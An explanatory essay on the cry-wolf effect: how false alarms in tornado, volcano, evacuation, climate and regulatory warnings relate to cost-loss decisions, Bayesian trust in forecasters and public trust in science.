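# Failed forecasts, alarm-driven policy and public trust in science

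## Forecasts, warnings, policies and the kinds of trust at stake

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings or act on them. The name comes from Aesop's fable, retold in the Library of Congress' *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, in which a boy twice tricks villagers into running to the pasture by shouting that a wolf is attacking. When a real wolf comes, nobody answers his cry, and the wolf kills many of the sheep. People now use the phrase for almost any danger that experts warn of but that does not materialize, such as an epidemic that remains small. They also use it for the larger worry that the public may stop trusting science if governments act on such warnings at great expense and nothing happens.

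That use of the fable leaves out the boy's lie, which is central to its moral. A forecaster who warns of a tornado that never touches down may have read the radar correctly and given honest odds. Writers have long extended the fable from lies to errors. The eighteenth-century translator Samuel Croxall applied it to politics, and asked how people could recognise real public dangers once imaginary ones had worn the cry "quite stale and threadbare".

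People disagree about whether a false alarm means someone was at fault. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people in US counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. Asked what a false alarm is, about 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true ("weathermen aren't perfect", one said), and another 35% described a warning without just cause. Some of this second group had in mind a spotter's honest mistake, but one said "they lied to us". The sample was not representative, since only 11% of the numbers called yielded an interview and older white women were over-represented.

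### From forecast to distrust

The claim about science is that a forecast of some event causes alarm, which leads to a costly policy, and then the event does not happen. People supposedly then blame the forecasters and come to distrust the science behind the forecast, or all science.

Different people are responsible for forecasts, warnings and policy responses. Scientists make forecasts, which are statements about what will happen or how likely it is. A warning turns a forecast into advice to act and may come from the forecasting agency, a mayor or a television presenter. The policy response is what an authority decides to do, based on costs, values and politics as well as the forecast.

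Issuing a warning requires more information than making a forecast. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, point out that a person making a prediction can often just pick the most likely outcome, but a person issuing a warning also needs to know the losses from each combination of warning and outcome, which differ from one party to the next. A false alarm may waste a householder's afternoon and damage the agency's reputation, while a missed event may destroy the householder's home. They examined the tool that helped forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, choose between green, yellow, amber and red warnings, and found no explicit statement of such losses behind it. When they specified plausible losses for a typical member of the public and applied them to rainfall in the English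 county of Devon, their system issued more high-level warnings than the Met Office tool did.

An apparently failed forecast or an unpopular policy does not necessarily reduce trust in science as a whole. The forecast may be sound and the policy wasteful, in which case the complaint is against ministers. The predicted event may not happen because the policy worked. People may be angry with the government without thinking less of scientists, or they may stop trusting one agency but still trust their doctor.

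### Counting false alarms

Forecasters evaluate their forecasts with a table of four outcomes: a warning followed by the event (a hit), a warning with no event (a false alarm), an event with no warning (a miss), and neither (an all clear). A classic set of counts comes from Sergeant John Finley, who in 1884 began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives his record.

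| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 all clears |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. If each tornado forecast counts as a warning, Finley's ratio is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Finley instead advertised his accuracy, claiming that more than 95% of his forecasts were right. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy was high in both cases mostly because tornadoes are rare.

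In the same table, Finley raised the alarm on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, or 2.6%. So it is correct to say both that nearly three in four of his alarms were false and that he rarely raised the alarm when there was no tornado. Some writers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that were false, and others use it for the share of tornado-free occasions on which an alarm was raised.

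The false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings is still high. Trainor and colleagues put it at 74% over the previous five years. Its similarity to Finley's figure means little, because he covered whole regions for hours at a time and today's warnings cover a small area for a short period. The National Weather Service, the US agency that issues the warnings, aims only to keep the ratio at or below 71%, and it did so in nine of the twelve years from 2011 on that Bewley, Brinson and colleagues examined in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025).

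Forecasters could lower the false alarm ratio by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would miss more tornadoes. Something like this seems to have happened after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. False alarms became slightly rarer, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning, and people got less notice of the rest. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they cite research suggesting that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning.

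### When a warning is worth obeying

Whether a 74% false-alarm ratio is unacceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. The standard cost-loss rule is to take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If sheltering has a cost of 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the threshold is 1/20, so sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of the storm is above 5%.

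Suppose that a forecaster warns whenever the chance of a storm reaches 10%, and that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Someone who obeys ten such warnings pays 10 in total. Someone who ignores them loses 20 on average, because about one of the ten storms arrives. Obeying is the better policy, even though about nine of the ten warnings are false alarms.

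Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this calculation to Aesop's village. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 by running to the pasture, responding costs $60. A wolf takes perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. An honest boy should therefore have shouted whenever he thought there was more than a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his shouts might then have been false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

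Finley's forecasts come out surprisingly well on the same test. CAWCR gives the method: charge the cost of precaution for every hit and false alarm, and the full loss for every miss. At prices of 1 and 20, a person who sheltered whenever Finley forecast a tornado would have paid 100 for sheltering and 460 for the 23 misses, 560 altogether. Never sheltering would have cost 1,020, and sheltering every time 2,803. Forecasts that were wrong 72% of the time when they mattered would have cut the bill nearly in half. (This treats any tornado in the region as a direct hit. Most people in a region escape most tornadoes, so a real household's sums would be far less favourable.)

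The threshold also varies from person to person. People in mobile homes are supposed to leave and find other shelter, which is slower and riskier than walking down to a basement. If that costs them 4 instead of 1, their threshold is 20%, and they would be right to ignore a warning with a 10% chance of being right, even though their neighbours with basements should act on it. The threshold depends on how well the measure works too, so a shelter that prevents only half the loss doubles it from 5% to 10%. As Roulston and Smith argue, a forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning has assumed a cost-loss ratio on everyone's behalf, usually without saying which.

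An overreaction is a response that costs more than the evidence available at the time justified. A 10% chance of losing 20 to a storm justifies spending up to 2 on a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. Spending 1 is therefore not an overreaction even if the storm misses, and spending 5 is one even if it hits, so people who judge by the outcome will get both cases wrong.

Public policies are harder to evaluate than an hour spent in a basement, because authorities often do not know how well a measure works. Bajrai and Azhar (2026), in *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, consider what health officials should do when meteorologists forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall and heat around the world. They distinguish evidence of a risk from evidence that a measure triggered by the forecast would reduce it. Checking laboratory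 supplies is cheap and useful anyway, so officials can start early on weak evidence. Expensive or disruptive measures need stronger, more local evidence and dates set in advance for deciding whether to stop. On this view, an authority can overreact to an excellent forecast by choosing a measure without good reason to think it will work, or by continuing a sensible one after the evidence has changed.

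### Four things that people call forecast error

When the event does not come, the commonest complaint is that the forecast was wrong. That can mean four quite different things.

Roulston and Smith note that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms, so a single false alarm may be bad luck and cannot show that the forecaster was wrong. If ten independent warnings each carry a true 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that all ten will be false alarms. The chance of an unbroken run of false alarms falls below one in twenty only when the run reaches 29. Tornado forecasters build up a record of that length quickly, but people who warn of pandemics do not, so both they and the public must judge their forecasts on much less evidence.

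Poor calibration is a real fault. If events that forecasters put at 10% happen only 2% of the time, then in the sheltering example the true chance is below the 5% threshold and obeying the warnings is no longer worthwhile. The Met Office tool was also poorly calibrated. It ran a weather model 51 times and used the share of runs showing heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain. When no run showed it, the implied chance was zero, which no forecaster believes. Economou and colleagues compared these raw shares with the rain that fell in Devon over two winters, found them unreliable, and showed that warnings based on them led to higher losses than warnings based on corrected probabilities. It would be reasonable for a user to trust the raw shares a little less after that.

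Errors can enter when people repeat a sound forecast. In July 2026 the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, reported that a strong El Niño was developing, and stressed that the seasonal outlooks for heat and rain were probabilistic and varied by place. Bajrai and Azhar distinguish between predicting the state of the Pacific, the weather in a particular region, and the illness that follows. Confidence drops at each step. In Botswana, for instance, researchers linked more childhood diarrhoea to La Niña, the opposite phase. A headline writer or minister who turns the Pacific forecast into a prediction of a national epidemic has made a new forecast with little evidence, and if the epidemic doesn't come, the meteorologists look foolish. Scientists can make the same mistake in their own press releases.

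The last case is a conditional projection whose conditions changed. A conditional projection states what would happen under given assumptions, for example if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose a team projects 10,000 hospital patients if life goes on as normal, but people stay at home and 2,000 arrive. The gap of 8,000 doesn't measure the team's error. A fair test would run the model with what people actually did and check whether it gives a number near 2,000. An averted disaster and a bad projection look alike from outside because in both cases the predicted harm doesn't happen.

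### What people stop trusting

"Trust in science" is a loose name for several beliefs. Trust in a forecaster is a belief that a person or agency is honest and competent. A forecaster can be one without being the other, and the villagers in Aesop's fable doubted the boy's honesty, not his ability to spot a wolf. Trust in a model is a belief that its numbers are calibrated. Trust in scientists is a belief about the motives and skill of a whole profession. Trust in science as a method is a belief that testing claims against evidence is a good way to find things out.

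People can lose one of these kinds of trust and keep the others, and losing one can even depend on keeping another. For example, someone who stops trusting a model because events it gives a 10% chance happen only 2% of the time is relying on the scientific method of checking predictions against outcomes. Distrust of a badly calibrated model is justified. Distrust becomes harmful when it goes further than the error warrants, as when someone hears of one failed epidemic forecast and stops trusting vaccines.

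Compliance means doing what a warning advises, and it can change without any change in trust. Bajrai and Azhar observe that advice to keep cool does little for people who cannot afford cooling, however much they believe the forecast. In the tornado survey, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, but their trust did not predict whether they took protective action. The conventional theory therefore needs separate evidence for each of its two steps. As Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) describe it, errors undermine the credibility of the warning system, and people then become less likely to comply.

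Roulston and Smith worked out what follows if compliance falls as false alarms rise. For example, if a warning is issued at a 10% chance of the event, and sheltering means a loss of 1 while being caught unsheltered means a loss of 20, the average loss per person is 1 if everyone complies, 1.5 if half do and 2 if nobody does. A forecaster may then do better by warning less often and being believed more. Their simplest version assumes that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so warnings issued at 30% get 30% compliance. When the loss from taking precautions is very small compared with the loss from being caught, the best threshold is then about 58%, compared with almost zero for a fully compliant public. That is close to the 60% the Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

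The match is suggestive, but Roulston and Smith assumed their link between threshold and compliance for its simplicity, and they called the real relationship poorly understood. They also found that when events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost, because such a public would heed only near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur.

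## The view that false alarms use up credibility

Roulston and Smith assumed that people obey warnings less when the warnings are often wrong. Many people who work on warnings hold a stronger view, in which credibility is like a bank balance. Each false alarm draws it down, and once it runs out, nobody believes the warner even when the danger is real.

In 2010 the US National Weather Service said it wanted fewer false alarms because it expected them to make the public complacent, according to *Crying Wolf*, an article from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC. In *The Problem of False Alarms*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) discussed the claim that frequent sirens had trained people in Joplin, Missouri, not to act before a tornado killed about 160 people there in 2011. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* applied the idea to science and regulation, looking back 30 to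 50 years at public alarms about risks such as nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. He concluded that officials who act fast on a false warning waste money, frighten people needlessly, and lose credibility they will need for the next risk.

### Breznitz's experiments on fear

The experimental case for this view starts with *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In his laboratory, he threatened people with something painful, cancelled the threat, then threatened them with something similar and measured their fear. The cancelled threat left them less afraid of the next one. He called this the false alarm effect and considered it fairly strong and reliable.

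He then varied how early he cancelled the threat, how probable it was and how the warnings were paced. He also let people protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false.

However, someone who has sat through one threat may be less afraid during the next and still believe it, just as people are often calmer on a second visit to the dentist. Breznitz's basic measure is therefore better evidence that false alarms dull people's reactions than that they destroy trust in whoever gave the warning. His subjects could also see unusually clearly that each alarm was false, because the experimenter who made the threat also cancelled it.

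### What a villager learns from a false alarm

There is a good argument that a perfectly rational person would also lose trust. Suppose a villager thinks the boy is equally likely to be a good lookout, whose warnings are right half the time, or a poor one, whose warnings are right one time in ten. The villager will run to the pasture only if the chance of a wolf is above 20%.

If 2,000 such boys, 1,000 good and 1,000 poor, all shout, 500 good boys and 100 poor ones will be right. The chance of a wolf is therefore 600 in 2,000, or 30%, and the villager runs. If there is no wolf, the boy must be one of the 500 good or 900 poor boys who were wrong. If those 1,400 shout again, 250 good boys and 90 poor ones will be right, so the chance is 340 in 1,400, or 24%, and the villager runs again. A second false alarm leaves 250 good boys and 810 poor ones, of whom 125 and 81 would be right next time.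 The chance is then 206 in 1,060, or 19%, and the villager stays at home.

| What the villager has seen | Good boys left | Poor boys left | Chance that the next cry is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| One false alarm | 500 | 900 | 24% |
| Two false alarms | 250 | 810 | 19% |
| Two false alarms, then a wolf | 125 | 81 | 34% |

If the third cry is real, the villager's estimate that the boy is good rises to 34%, higher than it was at the start. A good boy's cry is five times as likely as a poor boy's to be followed by a real wolf, while a poor boy's cry is only 1.8 times as likely as a good boy's to be a false alarm. One correct warning therefore outweighs two false alarms, though the villager learns that the warning was correct by losing sheep.

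The villager will sometimes be unlucky without having made a mistake. A good lookout's first two alarms are both false a quarter of the time, and the villager then gives up on him even though his warnings are worth heeding.

False alarms reduce the villager's trust only if the villager doesn't know how good the boy is. If the boy is known to be good, the chance of a wolf is 50% at every cry and the villager should always run; if he is known to be poor, the chance is always 10% and the villager should never run. In both cases, a false alarm doesn't change the chance that the next warning is right. A long record gives the villager something close to this knowledge. A villager who starts out 90% sure that the boy is good gives up only after six false alarms in a row, and a good boy has a 1 in 64 chance of producing such a run.

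If the villager expects a good lookout to be right nine times out of ten, not five, the chance of a wolf starts at 50% and falls to 18% after a single false alarm, so the villager gives up at once. People who expect experts to be nearly always right will punish errors that good experts often make. Explaining a false alarm can help preserve trust. If the boy saw a large dog in bad light, a good lookout might have shouted too, so the villager has learned little about the boy. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) similarly says that an explained false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response, but that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time.

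Finally, false alarms should stop villagers from responding only if their threshold for acting is high enough. In Roulston and Smith's village, a run to the pasture is worthwhile at a 10% chance of a wolf. Even a boy known to be a poor forecaster meets that standard, so no number of false alarms should keep those villagers at home.

### Slovic's asymmetry principle

The villager gained more trust from one success than he had lost from two failures. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that real trust usually works the other way, in that people build it slowly and can lose it in an instant. If this asymmetry principle applies to warnings, false alarms reduce credibility much faster than accurate warnings build it.

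Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run, some good and some bad, asked how much each would change their trust in the managers, and found that bad news changed it more. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad items lowered trust by 4.73 on average, while good ones raised it by 3.07. Slovic attributed the difference partly to bad news coming as definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is vague. Nobody can say, for example, how many good events a day of safe operation contains. Forecasters have the same problem, since television covers a needless evacuation but not an uneventful day with no warning.

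But none of the 45 statements described a false alarm. Those that damaged trust most included falsified records, employees drunk on the job and a cover-up, while a serious accident that the staff brought under control was among the least damaging. The villager's reasoning explains this pattern quite well. Well-run plants almost never falsify records, so news that one has done so is strong evidence against its managers. Badly run plants often go a year without an accident, so a quiet year is only weak evidence of good management. Honest and competent forecasters often issue false alarms, so a false alarm is also weak evidence against a forecaster, unless people take it for a lie. I therefore think Slovic's result supports the fable's original moral, about lying, much better than it supports the modern use of the phrase.

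Prior beliefs also explain part of the asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found, like Slovic, that bad events affected trust more than good ones. They questioned what this meant, because much of the British public already disliked such food and bad news may have matched their existing views. Eiser and White describe a more direct test, in which they presented the same kind of good and bad events as happening in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news counted for more in the nuclear industry, but good news counted for more in pharmaceuticals. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two further surveys in which people's reactions were also related to both the kind of news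 and how much they already trusted the industry.

Even a disaster may change attitudes less than the principle suggests. Eiser surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier views were still a good guide to their later ones. Eiser and White also report that one type of error by a decision-maker raises trust, which would not happen if trust worked like a simple bank balance.

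The asymmetry holds where people already distrust the source. One false alarm may confirm their suspicions of an agency, but it may do very little harm to trust in a well-liked weather service.

### Predictions that can only fail

Credibility is hardest to win back after false alarms about a global catastrophe, because a correct warning would be confirmed only by the catastrophe itself. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that apocalyptic forecasts have no earlier successes to draw on and that people observe them only when they fail.

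Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 were stated without any mention of uncertainty. If false alarms use up credibility, each of those 48 failures reduced it, and no prediction had come true to restore it.

How much those 48 failures should count depends on what the forecasters claimed. If each prediction had carried an independent 1% chance, there would be a 62% chance that none of the 48 came true, so the record wouldn't count against the forecasters. At 10% each, the chance falls below 1%. A failure counts much more heavily against a forecaster who named a date and expressed no doubt than against one who gave either of those probabilities. But the predictions weren't independent. Many concerned the same planet over the same decades, and people who took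 their ideas from one another were bound to be wrong together, so the 48 amount to far fewer separate tests.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, and that forecasts mentioning it had a smaller presence online. People are therefore more likely to see the less careful forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that climate scientists who try to present a united front make the danger seem more serious but undermine their own credibility.

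### Evacuation orders that nobody believes

People may also disbelieve a warning when there have been no false alarms, if they know that the warner has little to lose by warning. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019) modelled this in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In their model, an authority has a detector, such as a smoke alarm, and decides whether to order an evacuation. An evacuee knows how accurate the detector is but sees only the order. The evacuee works out how likely a real threat is, then uses the cost-loss rule to decide whether to leave.

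Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a threat, that the detector is right 80% of the time, and that the evacuee and the authority each lose 100 if the threat is real and the evacuee stays. The evacuee loses 20 by leaving, so leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of a threat is at least 20%. The authority loses 1 if the evacuee leaves and another 1 by issuing the order. When the detector sounds, the chance of a threat is 31%, so the evacuee would leave. When it is silent, the chance is 2.7%, so the evacuee would stay, but the authority would still rather lose 2 than face that chance of losing 100.

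If people always obeyed, the authority would order an evacuation whatever the detector showed. An order would then give the evacuee no information, so the chance of a threat would be back to 10% and the evacuee would stay. If people never obeyed, the authority would give no orders, to save money. The two sides can settle at an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. The authority orders an evacuation every time the detector sounds and about 22% of the times it is silent. Those extra orders lower the chance of a threat when an order is given to exactly 20%, and people obey about 59% of the time.

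If leaving means a loss of more than 31 for the evacuee, obeying an order isn't worthwhile even when the authority gives it because the detector has sounded. So the evacuee ignores every order, and the authority stops giving them.

A more accurate detector solves the problem. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the chance of a threat when it is silent is only 1.2%, so an evacuation is no longer worth 2 to the authority. It gives orders only when the detector sounds, the evacuee knows this, and everyone leaves. Making orders more burdensome for the authority has the same effect. If giving an order lowers the authority's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the authority needs a 3% chance of a threat before it acts, and the chance when the detector is silent is only 2.7%. Rigos and colleagues consider this remedy wasteful, because the extra burden only makes orders more believable, and they prefer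 better detection. They also recommend telling people when an evacuation is a drill.

Their numerical example doesn't work, as far as I can tell. They give a worker a 1 in 2,000 chance of a threat, a possible loss of $1.5 million and a cost of $200 for leaving, and they conclude that the worker will only sometimes obey when the detector is 80% accurate. But leaving is worth about $740 to that worker before any order arrives, so the worker should obey even an order that carries no information. The general mechanism still works if the threat is rare enough that people wouldn't leave without new information.

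The game is played once, so there are no past alarms to reduce credibility. People in it doubt warnings for a different reason, that those who order a precaution often don't pay for it. Better forecasting reduces this doubt, and so does making the authority share the cost.

### Warning less often to be believed

Roulston and Smith's best threshold of 58%, for a public that complies less as false alarms rise, comes from a short calculation. Call the threshold *t*, which under their simple assumptions is also the share of people who comply. Storms forecast below the threshold catch everyone. Storms forecast above it catch only the share 1 − *t* who ignore the warning. The average loss per person, as a fraction of the loss from being caught, is then

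*t*²/2 + (1 − *t*)(1 − *t*²)/2 = (1 − *t* + *t*³)/2,

which is smallest when 3*t*² = 1, or *t* = 0.58.

A forecaster who warns at a 10% probability cuts losses by only about a tenth compared with never warning, because only one person in ten listens. Warning at 58% cuts them by 38%. In the same calculation, the best threshold changes to 33% if the public is more tolerant, with half of the people always complying and the other half joining in gradually as the threshold rises.

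A higher warning threshold preserves credibility by reducing false alarms, but it also means more missed storms. At a threshold of 58%, a third of all storms in this example arrive with no warning. That may still be the best available policy, but only if compliance falls as steeply as Roulston and Smith assumed. If it doesn't, the forecaster has left people unwarned for no benefit.

### Do people notice, count and blame?

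In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers can see that there is no wolf, remember the previous false alarm and know who raised it. Most people who receive public warnings are not in that position.

People may not notice false alarms. In the tornado survey by Trainor and colleagues, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict residents' estimates of it, although it did predict whether they took protective action. The second result is awkward for critics of the cry-wolf view, but also for the argument that people learn from false alarms, because residents seem to have responded to a record they couldn't describe. That argument is stronger where everyone hears every alarm. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in Nautilus, covers Carnation, Washington, where a siren gave eight false alarms and residents stopped evacuating.

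People may also count false alarms differently from the forecaster. A reader who commented on Schneier's article objected that an air raid siren is not a false alarm just because the bomb misses your house. A household that counts only direct hits will think nearly every tornado warning is false, while one that counts any damage nearby will think far fewer are. People can even count a successful warning as a false one. In one version of the fable, the boy does see a wolf, but the villagers scare it away with their noise as they approach, then blame him for raising a false alarm.

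Keeping an accurate count of right and wrong forecasts can increase trust, so a forecaster with a good record should want people to know it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products with the help of an automatic aid. Students relied too little on an aid that was right 90% of the time, but they trusted it and relied on it more when they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

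Lastly, the view assumes that people blame false alarms on whoever raised them. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises a study by Brenda Mackie of people living in bushfire-prone parts of Australia. Mackie found that warning fatigue was real and reduced people's attention to warnings, but it was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. She linked this to unofficial warnings, such as winter news reports about the fires to come. If she is right, journalists' alarms reduced attention to the fire service's warnings, and the service could not have solved the problem by eliminating its own false alarms.

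## The view that fear of false alarms is the greater danger

Other risk researchers worry more about people who see a danger but keep quiet, or wait for better evidence, because a false alarm would be embarrassing. Under the cost-loss rule, forecasters should warn even at low probabilities when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so a good warning system will often raise false alarms. On this view, forecasters who protect their reputation for accuracy will warn too late.

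Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, retells the fable with an honest boy. He shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. Fewer come the next day. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe, and should not take them as strong evidence that it will never happen. The essay's examples are SARS and H1N1, which led people to dismiss pandemic warnings before Covid-19. (Woods writes that H1N1 never became a pandemic. It did in 2009, though it was much milder than many had feared.)

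In the parable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf arrives early. If there is a 5% chance of a wolf each time the boy cries, the chance that one appears in the first three cries is only 14%, and it takes 14 cries before a wolf is more likely than not to have appeared. A boy who gives exactly the right odds will therefore usually look foolish for much longer than the boy in the parable did.

### Volcanoes and close calls

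Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated this trade-off for volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. They ran a machine-learning model on old seismic recordings and compared the cost of acting on every alarm with the cost of never acting. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have raised 40 false alarms. Acting on its warnings would still have cut losses by about 90%, because closing hiking trails is cheap.

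Researchers studying eruption forecasts for Whakaari, a New Zealand island volcano where 22 people died in 2019, assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. On these assumptions, a miss costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms, and acting on the forecasts would have cut total costs by more than 30%.

These savings assume that people always leave when told to, which proponents of the cry-wolf view dispute. The Ontake result is also based on a single eruption. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, there had been no serious eruption for years, so by the end of the period false alarms had cost more than doing nothing. Anyone judging the system then would have wanted to scrap it, but Ardid and colleagues still expected it to pay for itself in the long run.

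Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) that some warnings counted as false alarms were nearly right. The usual table of hits and false alarms has no category for close calls, so forecasters record a warning the same way whether a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or nothing happens. People who learn that a tornado came close should trust the forecasters more, because the forecasters had detected a real danger.

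Forecasters need to decide before the event what counts as a close call, or they could relabel almost any false alarm as one. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a close call. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found in 2011 that people who had escaped harm in earlier storms by luck could become less inclined to protect themselves against the next hurricane.

### Scientists who hold back

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalled a lawyer for car manufacturers asking him in court to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails. He called one cause of this reticence the "John Mercer effect", after a scientist who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might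 disintegrate. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority and funding from it. He also recalled that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels.

Hansen admitted that he could not prove any of this, and his own forecast shows why other scientists might have had good reason to hesitate. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that the contribution would double every decade, which adds up to about 5 metres by the end of the century. Doubling every twenty years would instead add about half a metre. Nobody could measure the doubling time in 2007, and Hansen said he could not prove his choice was accurate. So far a ten-year doubling time looks too short, because satellite measurements that Otosaka and colleagues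 compiled in 2023 put the contribution for 2016 to 2020 at still only about 1 cm per decade.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for reticence in past projections. They relied mainly on earlier comparisons of actual outcomes with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| Projection | What happened | Result |
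|---|---|---|
| Sea level, IPCC 2001: rise of under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Global temperature, IPCC 2001 | Rise of 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Within range |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models for IPCC 2007 | The 2007 minimum was below the worst case | Too little melting |
| Temperature and sea level, IPCC 1990 | Both rose less than the central projection | Too high |

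Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. Fear of attack has the same effect.

The table supports a weaker claim, because temperatures after 1990 roughly matched projections. The evidence for a bias therefore comes mostly from ice and sea level, and the comparisons share much of their data. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg rejects the idea that scientists completely underestimated the problem and writes that their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

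Ignorance also explains some of the low figures. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, but left out the possibility that ice sheets would slide into the sea faster in future, because it did not trust the available models. Several of the scientists involved told Brysse's team that this was the best judgement possible at the time. However, people overlooked the caveat, and Hansen complained that news reports announced a "reduced" forecast.

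The interviews are better evidence that scientists hold back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. He attributed the difference to the danger of crying wolf. The ozone chemist Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that both underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

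Brysse and colleagues also show how one false alarm can make an agency cautious. In February 1992, after its aircraft found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical, NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was right, but late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole comparable to some over Antarctica did open over the Arctic.

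Experiments suggest that the fear is common outside science too. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly virus would emerge within three years. They rated their willingness to warn society at 5.25 out of 7 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they could not. In another, participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when warning of a 1% chance of 100 million deaths than of a 99% chance of one million, although the expected number of deaths was about the same. The differences are modest and the choices were imaginary, but the results are consistent with NASA's response.

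### How many regulatory alarms were false?

If officials often regulated harmless things, they would have good reason to hold back. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen (not the climate scientist) and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and searched the scientific literature themselves only if they found neither.

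Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed four: the US programme to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute. The rest were mostly alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms was misplaced, and suggested that some industries had deliberately encouraged it.

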